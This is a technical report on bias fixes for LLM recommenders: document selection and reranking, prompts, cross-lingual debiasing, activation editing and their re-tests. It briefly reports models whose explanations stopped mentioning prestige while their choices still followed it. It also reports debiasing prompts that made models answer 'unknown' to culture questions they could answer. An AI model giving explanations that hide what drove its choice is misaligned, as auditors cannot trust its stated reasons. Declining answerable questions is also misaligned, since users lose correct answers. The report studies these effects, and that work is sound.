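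Suppose the search finds two biographies of men and one of a woman for every question. With invented weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and a leaning of −0.05, the order alone changes the prediction a great deal:

| Order | Calculation | Predicted $R$ | Women's share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, man, woman | −0.5 − 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.05 | −0.75 | 12.5% |
| Man, woman, man | −0.5 + 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.05 | −0.35 | 32.5% |
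| Woman, man, man | 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.05 | 0.05 | 52.5% |

The real weights differed between models. In the gender test, Llama gave the most weight to early documents and Qwen 2.5 7B gave more to later ones, while Gemma and Mistral weighted the documents more evenly. With five documents, some weights were negative. A document order that balances one model's answers may therefore not balance another's.

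Wu and colleagues had already found in a smaller test that document order strongly affected the model's gender bias. They gave Llama 3 the correct documents for both a man and a woman. The model favoured men by 13 percentage points when the man's document came first, but the gap was only 1 point when the woman's came first. Accuracy was about the same either way.

Zhao and colleagues report that their equation predicted output bias for unseen combinations in 17 of 24 settings, each with a different mix of model, type of bias and number of documents. With two documents, the equation explained at least 98.7% of the variation in gender bias for every model, but with five it explained only 39.8% for Gemma, perhaps because Gemma refused so many questions.

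### Choosing documents with the equation

FARO uses the fitted equation to select documents that are relevant but produce little predicted bias. It maximises total relevance minus $\mu R$, where $\mu$ sets the direction and strength of the correction. This gives each document $i$ a separate value at each position:

$$v_{i,p} = \text{Rel}_i - \frac{\mu}{|Q|}\, w_p\, a_i$$

Here $|Q|$ is the number of questions and $a_i$ is +1 for a woman's biography and −1 for a man's. If the answers favour men, $\mu$ has to be negative, which gives women's biographies a bonus. The program can then solve each question separately with a standard method for assigning items to places.

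In the example, even a tiny bonus moves the woman's biography to the top, because total relevance doesn't depend on order. A larger bonus also replaces men's biographies with less relevant biographies of women. Suppose a man's biography in second place has a relevance of 0.85 and the best unused biography of a woman has 0.80. Replacing his with hers lowers total relevance by 0.05 but improves the fairness part by $2 \times 0.3 \times |\mu| / |Q|$, so FARO makes the replacement once $|\mu| / |Q|$ exceeds about 0.083. FARO tries 81 values of $\mu$ and keeps the most relevant selection with a predicted bias between −0.1 and 0.1.

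The researchers then ran the models with the selected documents. In the gender test, the measured bias changed as follows:

| Model | Two documents | Three documents | Five documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.80 → 0.02 | −0.76 → −0.08 | −0.66 → −0.13 |
| Gemma | −0.49 → −0.09 | −0.47 → −0.10 | −0.42 → −0.25 |
| Mistral | −0.76 → 0.08 | −0.62 → −0.04 | −0.50 → −0.15 |
| Qwen | −0.76 → −0.02 | −0.65 → −0.08 | −0.48 → −0.09 |

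Bias fell in every case and met the target in nine of the twelve. Eight of the twelve political cases also met it. In the gender test, the selected documents scored between 0.83 and 0.99 for relevance, where 1 is the most relevant of the 20 candidates and 0 the least. Gemma's lower bias is harder to interpret because a refusal counts as zero bias and the paper reports refusal rates only for the untreated system.

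The target applies to the average over all 55 occupations, so a system could meet it by choosing women for every question about nurses and men for every question about engineers. FARO might make this more likely because it adds women's biographies where doing so reduces relevance the least, probably in occupations where the collection already has many women. A separate limit for each occupation would prevent this, but would require enough questions per occupation to estimate the bias.

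A developer could adapt the method to universities by using countries instead of genders and aiming for a reference share instead of zero. The published version handles only two groups, so it could balance African universities against all others, but not several regions at once.

### Equalising exposure in the search results

Tikoo's experiment adjusted the ranking without predicting how the model would respond. Tikoo asked GPT-4o-mini to name up to five role models or influential people in a field and gave it five biographies chosen from 50 candidates. Tikoo ran 80 trials of each of four ranking methods.

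The standard ranker kept the original order of relevance. The stochastic ranker chose documents partly at random, favouring the more relevant ones. The forced-exposure ranker picked about half of its documents from each gender. The representative stochastic ranker tracked women's exposure as it built the list and adjusted the chances of choosing a woman or a man to bring that exposure towards 50%.

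| Ranker | Women's exposure | Women's share of cited people | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.5% | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| Stochastic | 9.4% | 11.0% | 77.9% |
| Forced-exposure | 29.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% |
| Representative stochastic | 52.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

Randomness alone did not help women. Forcing a mix of documents more than doubled their exposure, but their share stayed well below half because women tended to appear lower in the list. If exposure falls with rank as in NDCG, women in fourth and fifth place in a list of five make up 40% of the list but get only 28% of the exposure.

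The representative ranker came close to equal exposure, but women made up 63% of the people cited in the answers, which is an over-correction if the target is parity. Utility was also 25.5 percentage points lower than with the standard ranker. Tikoo defines utility by how many people the model correctly cited from the documents, and attributes the drop to less relevant biographies. The score doesn't measure whether the people were good role models for the field, so it may miss some of the loss in quality.

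The forced-exposure ranker may be the better starting point, since it raised women's share without reducing utility. A developer could move women's biographies higher in small steps and check the model's answers after each one, because equal exposure may not produce equal recommendations.

### Which details the model relies on

A model may favour an option because of a prestigious detail in its document, even if another option fits the request better. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* tested this with eight models and 250 research questions in computer science. Each model chose one of ten papers. The researchers swapped details such as citation counts, publication venues and authors' affiliations between high-prestige and low-prestige papers, but kept the titles and abstracts the same.

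The recommendation changed in 39.2% of cases, ranging from 22.4% for GPT-5.4 to 63.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the models ran at their default settings, where they can give different answers to an identical request.

In a second test, the researchers inflated the details of papers with middling prestige. The recommendation changed in 21.7% of cases, and 68.2% of those changes were to a paper with higher prestige. However, models chose the inflated papers 27.1% of the time, only slightly more than the 25.6% expected by chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than expected. The results suggest that models respond to these details, but that the general pull towards prestige is weaker than the 39.2% might imply.

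Instructions helped only partly. Telling models not to consider fame or citation counts reduced changes after the swap from 44.2% to 41.9%, and a stronger instruction to judge only the abstract reduced them to 31.4%. With the milder instruction, the three most advanced models became more sensitive to prestige, by 3.9 percentage points on average. The stronger instruction reduced mentions of prestige in the models' explanations much more sharply than it reduced the changes, from 31.6% to 7.6%, so an auditor who read only the explanations would overestimate the improvement.

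These papers were already in the prompt, so the experiment tests how models use documents, separately from how a search finds them. A developer could run the same test on a university catalogue by swapping the world rankings of two entries and leaving their courses and fees alone. If the recommendations change with the rankings, the simplest remedy is to remove that field before the documents reach the model. This is reasonable as long as students who ask about rankings can still get them.

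Retrieved sources can also improve the quality of recommendations. In Ibrahim and Zaki's audit, the nursing homes that GPT-5.6 Terra recommended averaged 3.40 stars in official ratings without search and 4.44 with it, compared with 2.88 for all homes in the areas studied. With search, the share of recommended advisory firms with a misconduct disclosure fell from 18.3% to 1.7%, compared with 5.1% of firms on the register. This share fell partly because search shifted recommendations towards smaller firms, which have fewer disclosures.

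The kind of source seems to matter. Government websites made up 35.8% of the citations for nursing homes but only 0.3% for doctors, where the answers relied on marketing and booking pages and the audit found no clear evidence of better quality. The recommended restaurants mostly stood out for visibility. Without search, they had 3.6 times as many reviews as a typical restaurant, and with search they had 2.9 times as many, but their ratings were only about a tenth of a star higher either way. A university recommender might do better with an official register of accredited courses and fees than with the highest-ranking web pages.

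### Retrieval compared with asking for diversity

Scholar recommendations allow a direct comparison between retrieval and asking for a more diverse list. In the first audit of the series *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) found that models mostly named real physicists but underrepresented Asian scientists and favoured highly cited ones. In the second audit, Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) tested 22 models twice a day for a month. They checked the names against the American Physical Society's publication records and inferred gender and ethnicity from the names.

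They measured representation in two ways. Diversity is highest when a list is evenly divided between groups, while parity is highest when its shares match those in the publication records:

$$\text{Parity} = 1 - \frac{1}{2} \sum_{f} |p_f - q_f|$$

where $p_f$ is group $f$'s share of the list and $q_f$ its share of the records. These goals can conflict. If women made up 15% of the records, a list with 15% women would score 1 for parity but 0.61 for diversity. A list with 50% women would score 1 for diversity but 0.65 for parity.

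In the study, requests for only women caused the largest drop in parity, while requests for only men had little effect. With the invented share of 15%, a list of only women would score 0.15 for parity and a list of only men 0.85, so much of the difference follows from the formula. The formula does not explain why the models named fewer verifiable physicists when asked for only women or for a balance of genders, but remained accurate when asked for only men.

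The researchers tested retrieval with web search on two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For lists of the top 100 physicists, they compared it with prompts that asked for diversity:

| Change to the system | Diversity and parity | Share of names that were real physicists |
|---|---|---|
| Request for diversity | Higher | Lower |
| Web search | Lower | Almost unchanged; slightly higher for Flash |
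| Both | Higher than with search alone, but lower than with the request alone | Lower than with search alone |

Espín-Noboa and Méndez say that retrieval mainly improves technical quality, but their detailed results are less favourable. Most of the names were already real without retrieval, which left little room for improvement, and Flash more often failed to produce a usable list when it used search. In the other tasks, such as finding physicists in a given field, search also reduced diversity but left parity mostly unchanged.

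This result probably differs from the local-services audit because of what each model could name without search. GPT-5.6 Terra invented many doctors, so search could replace them with real ones. Gemini could already name real physicists, and web search seems to have narrowed the choice. Espín-Noboa and Méndez suggest adapting models with a knowledge graph of scholars. A catalogue built from publication records could also supply verified names that a web search ranks too low, but the catalogue's ranking would need the same checks.

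## Whether the fixes hold across regions and languages

The audit that found web search narrowed a geographic gap covered only the United States, and researchers have tested most of the other fixes in English. A university recommender may have users in Accra, São Paulo and Jakarta, so its developer needs to know whether a fix works there too.

A fix should be tuned on some countries and tested on others. With the university audit's 40 nationalities, a developer could choose the penalty's weight or the instruction's wording using 30 and hold out the other ten, including every country from one region. They would then compare the treated and untreated models on those ten, and repeat the test with a different region held out. Languages need the same kind of test, such as checking whether wording chosen in English and German also works in Portuguese.

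The results should show each region separately, because an average can hide a region where the fix made bias worse. Suppose a fix reduces the gender gap from 20 percentage points to 8 in four regions but raises it to 30 in a fifth. The average gap across the five regions still falls to 12.4 points.

Published studies only partly show whether the fixes hold across regions and languages. Some debias a model with English data and test it in other languages, but they score sentences or multiple-choice answers, not recommendations. Studies that test recommendations in several languages have measured the bias without trying to correct it. Work on regional preferences has a similar gap. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 neutral forced-choice questions to ten models and found scores from 2.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 9.5 for GPT-3.5, where a higher score means a stronger regional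 preference. It leaves multilingual prompts and debiasing to future work.

### Job suggestions in three languages

*Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues, 2025) is the largest multilingual test of recommendations in this report. In each request, a user asks for job ideas for a friend who has just been laid off and may have to return to their home country. The researchers varied the friend's home country (25 countries) and pronouns (four sets, including non-binary ones). They used three wordings and sent each version 50 times, for 15,000 requests per model and host country.

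The host countries were the United States and the United Kingdom for requests in English, the United States, Spain and Mexico for Spanish, and the United States and Germany for German. Five models from the Llama family answered in English, but only Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version answered in all three languages. The models received 300,000 requests in total. Another language model sorted the suggested jobs into 22 categories, and the researchers measured how far each distribution was from an even one.

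Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, were consistently less biased than their base versions by gender, by country and by the two combined. Llama 3 Instruct had the lowest gender-bias scores in every setting. Alpaca, a tuned version of Llama 2, was more even across countries than both Llama 2 and the newer Llama 3 base model.

Some of this difference may be noise. In English, the Llama 3 base model produced 7,837 jobs, while the tuned version produced 281,124. Across 25 countries, four pronoun sets and 22 categories, the base model averaged fewer than four jobs per combination and the tuned one about 128. Small counts look uneven even when the underlying rates are equal, so the base model would probably have scored worse even without any bias.

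The study also found biases against combinations of country and gender in models that looked fairly balanced on each alone. Suppose a model suggests care work to 40% of Colombian women, 10% of Colombian men, 10% of Canadian women and 40% of Canadian men. With equal group sizes, the rate is 25% for each gender and for each country, so separate parity tests for gender and country would show no disparity. A regional test should therefore report results for women and men separately within each country.

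The language of the request affected bias more consistently than the host country did. Spanish requests gave more balanced results with both Llama 3 models, while English and German often widened the inequalities. This is surprising, because Spanish marks gender more often than English does. The researchers suggest that models may give less weight to Spanish pronouns because speakers usually drop them.

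Further training in Basque, a language without grammatical gender, did not help. Latxa, a version of Llama 2 trained this way, had gender bias scores up to four times as high as Llama 2's when the host country was the United States. However, the researchers prompted it only in English.

### Separating language from country

*Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems* (Sah, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested film and music recommendations from Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers asked the model for 25 titles for fans of a given director or singer, with and without a demographic label. In English, the Jaccard similarity between the labelled and unlabelled lists varied across continents by 0.151 for films and 0.136 for music, a spread called the sensitive-to-neutral similarity range (SNSR).

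When the continent test was repeated in French, the lists for "African" and "Asian" users still resembled the neutral list less than those for "American" users did. Misspelled labels such as "Afrian" made the inequality worse. Across the misspelled and French prompts, similarity on a measure that accounts for ranking stayed above 0.72 in some cases but fell to 0.59 in others.

The film results worsened most in French because Gemini mixed French and English in its answers. A comparison that matches titles as text would count *Le Parrain* and *The Godfather* as different films, so translation may explain part of the difference. An auditor can avoid this mismatch by first converting every title to a catalogue number. French was the only other language in the test, and the researchers did not try a fix.

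Changing the language also doesn't specify the user's country. *Location Not Found* (2026) tested 32 models on questions whose answers depend on the country. American answers made up 26% of the reference data but 50% of the models' output. The excess ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points for Grok 4. Among countries that share a language, models tended to favour those with large populations, such as Brazil, and Western ones, such as Spain and France.

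A fix that works in Spanish may work mainly for people in Spain. Developers should test Spanish requests from Mexico and Colombia separately, with and without the country stated. Dialect may also matter. *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations* (2026) looked for bias with Southern American and Indian English but left corrections to later work.

### Carrying an English fix into other languages

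*Bias Beyond English* (Zhou and Lu, 2025) debiased a model with English text and measured the effect in four other languages. The model, XLM-RoBERTa, is an older and smaller kind that fills in missing words instead of writing answers. The test used 1,042 pairs of sentences, machine-translated from English, that differed in the group mentioned. The bias score measures how much the model's probabilities differ between the two sentences in a pair.

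The researchers tried three methods. Counterfactual data augmentation adds training text with swapped words, such as "businesswoman" for "businessman". Dropout switches off parts of the network at random during training. SentenceDebias is a projection method that uses English sentences to find the direction to remove. The bias scores fell by these percentages:

| Language | Data augmentation | Dropout | SentenceDebias |
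|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12.7% | 9.6% | 22.4% |
| Chinese | 5.3% | 2.7% | 38.0% |
| Russian | 6.3% | 5.0% | 23.9% |
| Thai | 3.9% | 4.6% | 34.3% |
| Indonesian | 5.1% | 5.1% | 22.9% |

Data augmentation was only 30–50% as effective in the other languages as in English. SentenceDebias worked at least as well in those languages as in English, which suggests that the model encodes groups in similar directions across languages. But Thai started with a score of 63, compared with 37 for English. The best treatment's 34% reduction would lower the Thai score to about 42, which is still worse than the untreated English score.

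A low bias score can also mean that a model doesn't understand the language. Zhou and Lu give this explanation for Qwen 2.5's low score in Thai. A projection that made a model worse at Thai could therefore appear to have reduced its bias.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) ran a similar test on chat models in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*. They fine-tuned Aya 23, Aya Expanse, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, each with 8 or 9 billion parameters, on English data. Their three bias benchmarks together covered about ten other languages, and the researchers tested the models' general language ability in 19.

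Fine-tuning on 95,000 sentences written to counter demographic bias reduced bias in the other languages on all three benchmarks in nearly every case. Preference training on 1,100 examples reduced bias on every benchmark only for the two Aya models. Fine-tuning's larger data set may explain part of the difference, since the researchers think more preference data would have helped.

The successful fine-tuning also made the models answer questions less accurately, use less varied words and reply more often in the wrong language. For example, a student who asks in Turkish might get an unbiased list of universities in English. Two of the benchmarks can't detect replies in the wrong language because they only compare the probabilities of ready-made sentences.

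The benefit also varied between languages. It was smaller for some with less training text, such as Maltese and Catalan, but it was also small for Spanish. Neplenbroek and colleagues recommend debiasing a model in the language people will use.

Fairness instructions are easier to translate. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, tested five in English and Dutch on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The models had to answer 70 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to approve a mortgage or admit a student. The best instruction combined equality rules, the role of an unbiased expert and step-by-step guidance. It reduced the difference between the most and least favoured groups by an average of 27% across both models and languages.

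Without a fairness instruction, the differences between groups in the main subject categories were 46% larger in Dutch than in English. If the instruction reduced both by the average of 27%, the Dutch gap would still be about 7% larger than the English gap without the instruction. The researchers also chose the best instruction using results from both languages, so neither language provides an independent test of it.

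### When debiasing removes cultural knowledge

A fix can transfer to another culture and still do harm there. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?*, built SOBACO, a Japanese test that pairs questions about bias with questions about culture. In one pair, Sato and Suzuki work together, and the model must say who is older. The right answer is "unknown" if the text adds only that Sato is bad with computers, but "Sato" if it adds that Sato will retire first.

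Other questions depend on Japanese customs. At the *Shichi-Go-San* festival, families celebrate girls aged three and seven and boys aged five. A model has to use learned information about gender to conclude that someone who celebrated at three and seven is a woman.

The researchers tried four debiasing prompts on ten models. The mildest just warned the model not to give a biased answer. Another let the model answer, then told it to remove any stereotypes and answer again. The table shows how often four of the models chose "unknown", which is right for every bias question but for only about 2% of the culture questions:

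| Model | Questions | Basic prompt | Warning | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Bias | 58% | 61% | 94% |
| | Culture | 25% | 30% | 84% |
| Swallow 70B Instruct | Bias | 50% | 50% | 84% |
| | Culture | 24% | 23% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Bias | 16% | 19% | 47% |
| | Culture | 7% | 11% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | Bias | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| | Culture | 17% | 21% | 23% |

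With the second-answer prompt, Llama made almost no biased choices, but it also stopped answering most culture questions. It chose "unknown" 84% of the time, so its accuracy on them fell from 53% to at most about 18%. The largest drop in accuracy for any model and prompt was 75%.

The prompt seems to have made Llama more reluctant to infer anything about age, gender or rank, whether or not the text supported it. Before the change, Llama chose "unknown" 33 percentage points more often for bias questions than for culture questions. Afterwards, the difference was 10 points, so it had become worse at telling the two apart. Tests of difference awareness measure this weakness. A university recommender with the same weakness might stop using a student's nationality to find scholarships open to them.

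Across all models and prompts, larger reductions in bias went with larger losses in cultural accuracy (correlation 0.61). Bias reduction had almost no correlation (0.03) with accuracy on general common-sense questions, such as naming a capital city. A developer who tests a debiased model only on general questions would therefore miss the loss of cultural accuracy.

The researchers also fine-tuned Swallow, a Japanese version of Llama, on BBQ questions about disability, nationality, appearance and religion. BBQ is based on American stereotypes, and SOBACO's Japanese questions cover age, gender and rank, so testing the model on SOBACO is close to a held-out test. Fine-tuning reduced bias on the Japanese questions but also lowered cultural accuracy, as prompting had.

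The DeepSeek model, which reasons before answering, started with the highest cultural accuracy, 67%, and the second-answer prompt barely reduced its ability to separate the two kinds of question. The trade-off may therefore be weaker in models that reason, but this evidence comes from only one such model and 66 pairs of question templates.

On SOBACO, the instruction-tuned models had higher bias scores than their base versions, which complicates the result on job suggestions. Llama 70B's score, for example, rose from 0.16 to 0.24. A model that ignores the text and picks names at random scores close to zero because it chooses against the stereotype as often as with it. Instruction tuning can therefore look good on one test and bad on another.

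### Different groups and reference shares

A fairness loss needs a list of groups, a set of examples and often a target share, and each of these may differ between countries. Huijzer and Chen included Turkish and Moroccan backgrounds in their test because these are large minorities in the Netherlands. They found that GPT-3.5 was significantly less likely to approve requests that described the person as Turkish, which a test with only American groups would have missed.

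Reference shares can cause the opposite problem, a correction where none is needed. Suppose women make up 20% of computing students in one country and 50% in another. To balance the first country's data, a developer would count each woman's example four times as much as each man's. With the same weights in the second country, women's examples would make up 80% of the total weight.

Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues used an even distribution across jobs as their reference, but they point out that a society may not need as many architects as teachers, and that the right mix of jobs may differ between countries. Their job categories also come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

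Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, tried to make a fairness loss easier to adapt. Their method has a language model write new example sentences for each culture, then fine-tunes the target model so that its predictions don't depend on the group mentioned. For $n$ versions of a sentence, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_i \,\|\, \bar{p}\right)$$

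where $p_i$ is the distribution of predicted words for version $i$ and $\bar{p}$ is the average of these distributions. The loss is zero when every group gets the same predictions.

They tested the method in English and French. French needed its own templates, because articles and adjectives have to agree with the gender of a noun. The researchers trained CamemBERT, a French model that fills in missing words, only on gender and race, then tested it on nine categories. A score of 50 means that the model prefers the stereotyped sentence half of the time:

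| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 57.0 | 52.3 |
| Race | 53.0 | 41.7 |
| Nationality | 62.5 | 37.9 |
| Disability | 62.1 | 77.3 |
| Overall | 57.4 | 50.7 |

The overall score is very close to the ideal of 50 only because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The scores for race and nationality went past 50, while the score for disability moved further from it. Averaged over the nine categories, the distance from 50 rose from 8.2 to 9.4. For a second French model, FrALBERT, the average distance fell from 12.2 to 8.9. The method can therefore help, but the overall score doesn't reliably show whether it has.

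Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet separate harmful stereotypes from harmless cultural knowledge, such as the fact that Christians are more likely than others to be in a church. Their loss function penalises both, which could cause the kind of damage that SOBACO measures.

### Swapping in local facts

Context data may avoid some of these problems because a developer can change it without retraining the model. A recommender for Ghana could use a Ghanaian catalogue with local fees and entry rules, and one for Brazil could use a Brazilian catalogue in Portuguese. Each could also have its own reference shares.

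*Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Dev and colleagues, 2025) compared models given no added context with models given context from a purpose-built knowledge base or from web search. Web search significantly improved answers to multiple-choice questions about national customs and institutions. But it also increased the risk of stereotyped judgements, and human evaluators did not find the models' writing more culturally familiar. The knowledge base helped less because it covered too little and searches of it often failed to find the right entry.

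A local catalogue could fail in the same two ways. Countries with few universities in international rankings may also lack a complete public register of courses and fees, so local data may be hardest to get where it is most needed. Asking for nearby options doesn't replace a catalogue, since the university audit's regional request improved results for Ghana and Nigeria but left India and Brazil at zero.

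Steering is another way to adapt a model to a culture without retraining it. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), steering Gemma 2 9B made its writing less stereotyped in every language tested except French, and more faithful to the culture in every language except Turkish. GPT-4o judged the writing, so the way it represents each culture may have affected the results.

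None of these experiments measured how recommendations change when one country's catalogue replaces another's. A direct test would change only the catalogue and keep the model, prompt and search settings the same. If women and men with the same interests get equally suitable courses in Ghana but not in Brazil, the developer can check whether the Brazilian entries are incomplete or whether the model uses them differently for each group.

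## Whether the fixes hold on other tasks, data sets and models

A fix can fail when the task, the data set or the model changes, even among users who share a country and a language. The reproduction of FACTER was an independent test, but most other re-tests are comparisons in papers that propose a new method, so the testers have an interest in the older methods doing badly.

### Reweighting on films and video games

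Li and colleagues re-tested reweighting in the paper that introduced FUDLR, a method that estimates the effect of removing biased training examples. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 65,536 examples each from MovieLens and Amazon's video game reviews, with 5,000 test cases for each data set. They also tried a re-ranking step that penalises popular items in the finished list. The long-tail share is the percentage of recommendations that go to the least popular 80% of titles.

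| Data | Method | Long-tail share, top 5 | Hit rate, top 5 | Hit rate, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | Untreated | 32.6% | 2.20% | 3.36% |
| MovieLens | Reweighting | 45.3% | 1.80% | 2.96% |
| MovieLens | Re-ranking | 40.8% | 1.02% | 2.30% |
| MovieLens | Both | 50.1% | 0.84% | 2.14% |
| Games | Untreated | 41.6% | 3.04% | 4.88% |
| Games | Reweighting | 35.3% | 1.35% | 2.70% |
| Games | Re-ranking | 39.2% | 1.56% | 2.50% |
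| Games | Both | 40.8% | 1.26% | 2.36% |

On films, reweighting brought in more obscure titles, and the top-five hits fell from 110 to 90, which could be chance. On games, it made the lists more dominated by popular titles and lost more than half of the 152 hits, far too many to be chance. (The hit rate of 1.35% would mean 67.5 hits in 5,000 cases, so that row may come from a different number of cases or an average of several runs.)

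MovieLens has about 253 ratings per film, while the games data set has about 29 per game. Reweighting makes a model depend more heavily on some examples, which is riskier when there are few per title.

The long-tail share may also be the wrong measure for games. It counts every additional obscure title as an improvement, but Jiang and colleagues designed reweighting to match recommendations to users' histories. If players choose popular games more often than the untreated model recommends them, the fall from 41.6% to 35.3% brought the recommendations closer to those histories, though the lost hits would still be a serious drawback.

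Uneven tuning probably explains less. Li and colleagues tried six values for each of FUDLR's three weights but don't describe a similar search for the older methods. Skipping that search could have hurt re-ranking, which depends on the size of its penalty, but is less likely to have hurt reweighting, which computes its weights from the data.

Reweighting did better in other papers that proposed rival methods. In the UFO experiments, it narrowed the genre gap on every data set with little loss of accuracy, though it widened some gaps in the BiFair experiments. Its effect on fairness therefore seems to vary with the data, but a halved hit rate is unusual. All of these tests compared groups of items, so they don't show how reweighting by gender or nationality would transfer.

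### UP5 on a Llama recommender

Li and colleagues also applied UP5's adversarial prompts, which hide a user's gender from a classifier, to the Llama film recommender. The top-20 hit rate fell from 3.36% to 3.16%, and the gap between men and women widened from 0.93 to 1.24 percentage points. Training took 59 hours instead of 35.

The re-test found no benefit from UP5, but it is only weak evidence that UP5 does harm. The lower hit rate amounts to ten fewer hits, and the gender gap widened by only about half its standard error.

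Hiding gender was also harder for UP5 in the new system, because the Llama recommender reads a list of film titles instead of a user number, so any information about gender is spread across the whole list. The re-test reports hit rates and parity gaps but no classifier score, so it's unclear whether the prompts failed to hide gender or hid it without making the recommendations fairer.

Two problems with the scoring make the comparison less reliable. The untreated model's demographic parity gap for the top five is 0.155 in one table and 0.636 in another, although its hit rates are identical in both. The paper also ranks methods by a combined score for accuracy and fairness that barely depends on the gender gap. Under the published formula, doubling the untreated model's top-five gap would lower its score by less than 0.1%, while losing a tenth of its hits would lower it by about 9%.

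Deleting gender from the prompt is a simpler remedy, but its effect on accuracy depended on when the researchers did it. When they trained the model with gender in the prompt and deleted it only at the time of use, the top-20 hit rate fell from 3.32% to 2.92%. A model trained and used without gender in its prompts reached 3.36%. These differences are again only about 20 hits, but there is no sign that stating gender made the recommendations more accurate.

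### From simple prompts to realistic ones

Changing the context can undo a fix even if the task stays the same. Karvonen and Marks found this when they added company details to hiring prompts. The resulting gap between demographic groups depended on the wording of the anti-bias instruction and reached 15 percentage points for some combinations of model, instruction and context.

Their alternative was to edit the model's internal activity. They found the directions associated with race and gender using short scenarios written by a language model, then applied the edit to real CVs from information technology. For a vector $v$ and a direction $u$ of length 1, the edit is

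$$v' = v - (u \cdot v - b)\,u$$

where $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along $u$. Suppose men's vectors average 2 along the gender direction and women's average 6. The edit moves every vector to 4 and leaves its other components alone. Ordinary projection would move every vector to 0, which is outside the range the model normally works with. In early trials, this left Gemma 3 unable to give valid answers.

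The edit also worked when the CV indicated race indirectly. Karvonen and Marks removed names and added membership of a college's alumni network. Two of the colleges, Howard and Morehouse, were historically Black, and two, Georgetown and Emory, were mostly white. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges despite the anti-bias instructions. In this test and another with a highly selective employer, the gaps reached 7.6 points, and the edit reduced them to about 2.5 points or less. The colleges may differ in prestige, but the edit used only directions for race and gender, so its success suggests that the models were responding to race.

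The hiring test is a stronger test of transfer than most, because the directions came from different text and different signals of identity. The fix may still not work elsewhere. Karvonen and Marks cite Nguyen and Tan, who removed race information from two smaller models in 2025 and roughly halved the bias, but their fix generalised poorly to other prompt templates. The hiring test also covered only two races and two genders, and its prompts usually had no detailed job description.

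### From one decision to a list

Editing a model's internal activity has worked less well for recommendations. The steering in *Fair on the Surface?* made the model's internal vectors for the paired prompts up to eight times as similar, but it made the recommended lists less alike.

Across six model families and three kinds of product, the correlation between changes inside the model and changes in the recommendation list rarely exceeded 0.22. A developer who measures only the internal changes could therefore conclude that a fix worked when users would see the opposite.

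The recommendation lists often changed a great deal. Changing the user's race moved Mistral 7B's film lists by an average distance of 0.983, where 1 means the lists have nothing in common. Some of that distance may be ordinary instability, since rewording the prompt alone moved the lists roughly half as far in Gan and Dong's tests of other models.

A gap is harder to compare with this kind of noise when a new test has more groups. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, point out that the range across several groups grows with the number of groups, even without bias. If each group's average has a standard error of one percentage point, chance alone produces an expected difference of about 1.1 points between two groups, but an expected range of about 2.5 points across six. An auditor who compares a six-group range with the difference between two repeated runs will therefore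 find, on average, 2.25 times as much apparent bias as noise in a perfectly fair model.

SNSR is also a range, so the same warning applies when a developer tests a gender-bias fix on race or nationality. To address this, the developer can compare six groups with six repeated runs, or shuffle the group labels many times and count how often chance produces an equally strong pattern.

Morla and colleagues applied their corrected methods to 7,909 decisions by four models in hiring, lending and medical triage. In four hiring cases, the shuffling test detected a difference between groups although the range was no larger than the noise. They describe the work as a measurement method, not a general finding about bias.

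### Spillover between attributes

Reducing bias on one attribute can make a model worse on another. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, gave three models preference training on 3,847 BBQ questions about gender and then tested them on nine other attributes. Half of the questions are ambiguous, so the right answer is "unknown", and the other half contain the answer. Accuracy on questions about physical appearance changed as follows:

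| Model | Too little information | Enough information | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% | 68.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% | 62.8% → 65.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% | 77.5% → 80.7% |

Overall scores rose for every attribute and every model, which hid the losses on physical appearance. The models became better at using evidence about appearance when the text supplied it, but also more likely to pick someone when it didn't.

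For most other attributes, accuracy improved even when information was missing. Llama's score rose by almost 12 points for race, but fell by 5.6 points for sexual orientation and 4.0 for disability. Qwen's published score for sexual orientation also fell, from 96.3% to 94.2%, but the 96.3% looks like a misprint. Qwen's other scores imply a starting value of about 94.4%, which would mean the score barely changed.

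Paraschou and colleagues measured accuracy, not bias. When the right answer is "unknown", a model that guesses against the stereotype scores as badly as one that guesses with it, so the results show more guessing about appearance but not necessarily more prejudice. They also trained and tested on the same benchmark, which may have made the improvements on other attributes look more general than they are.

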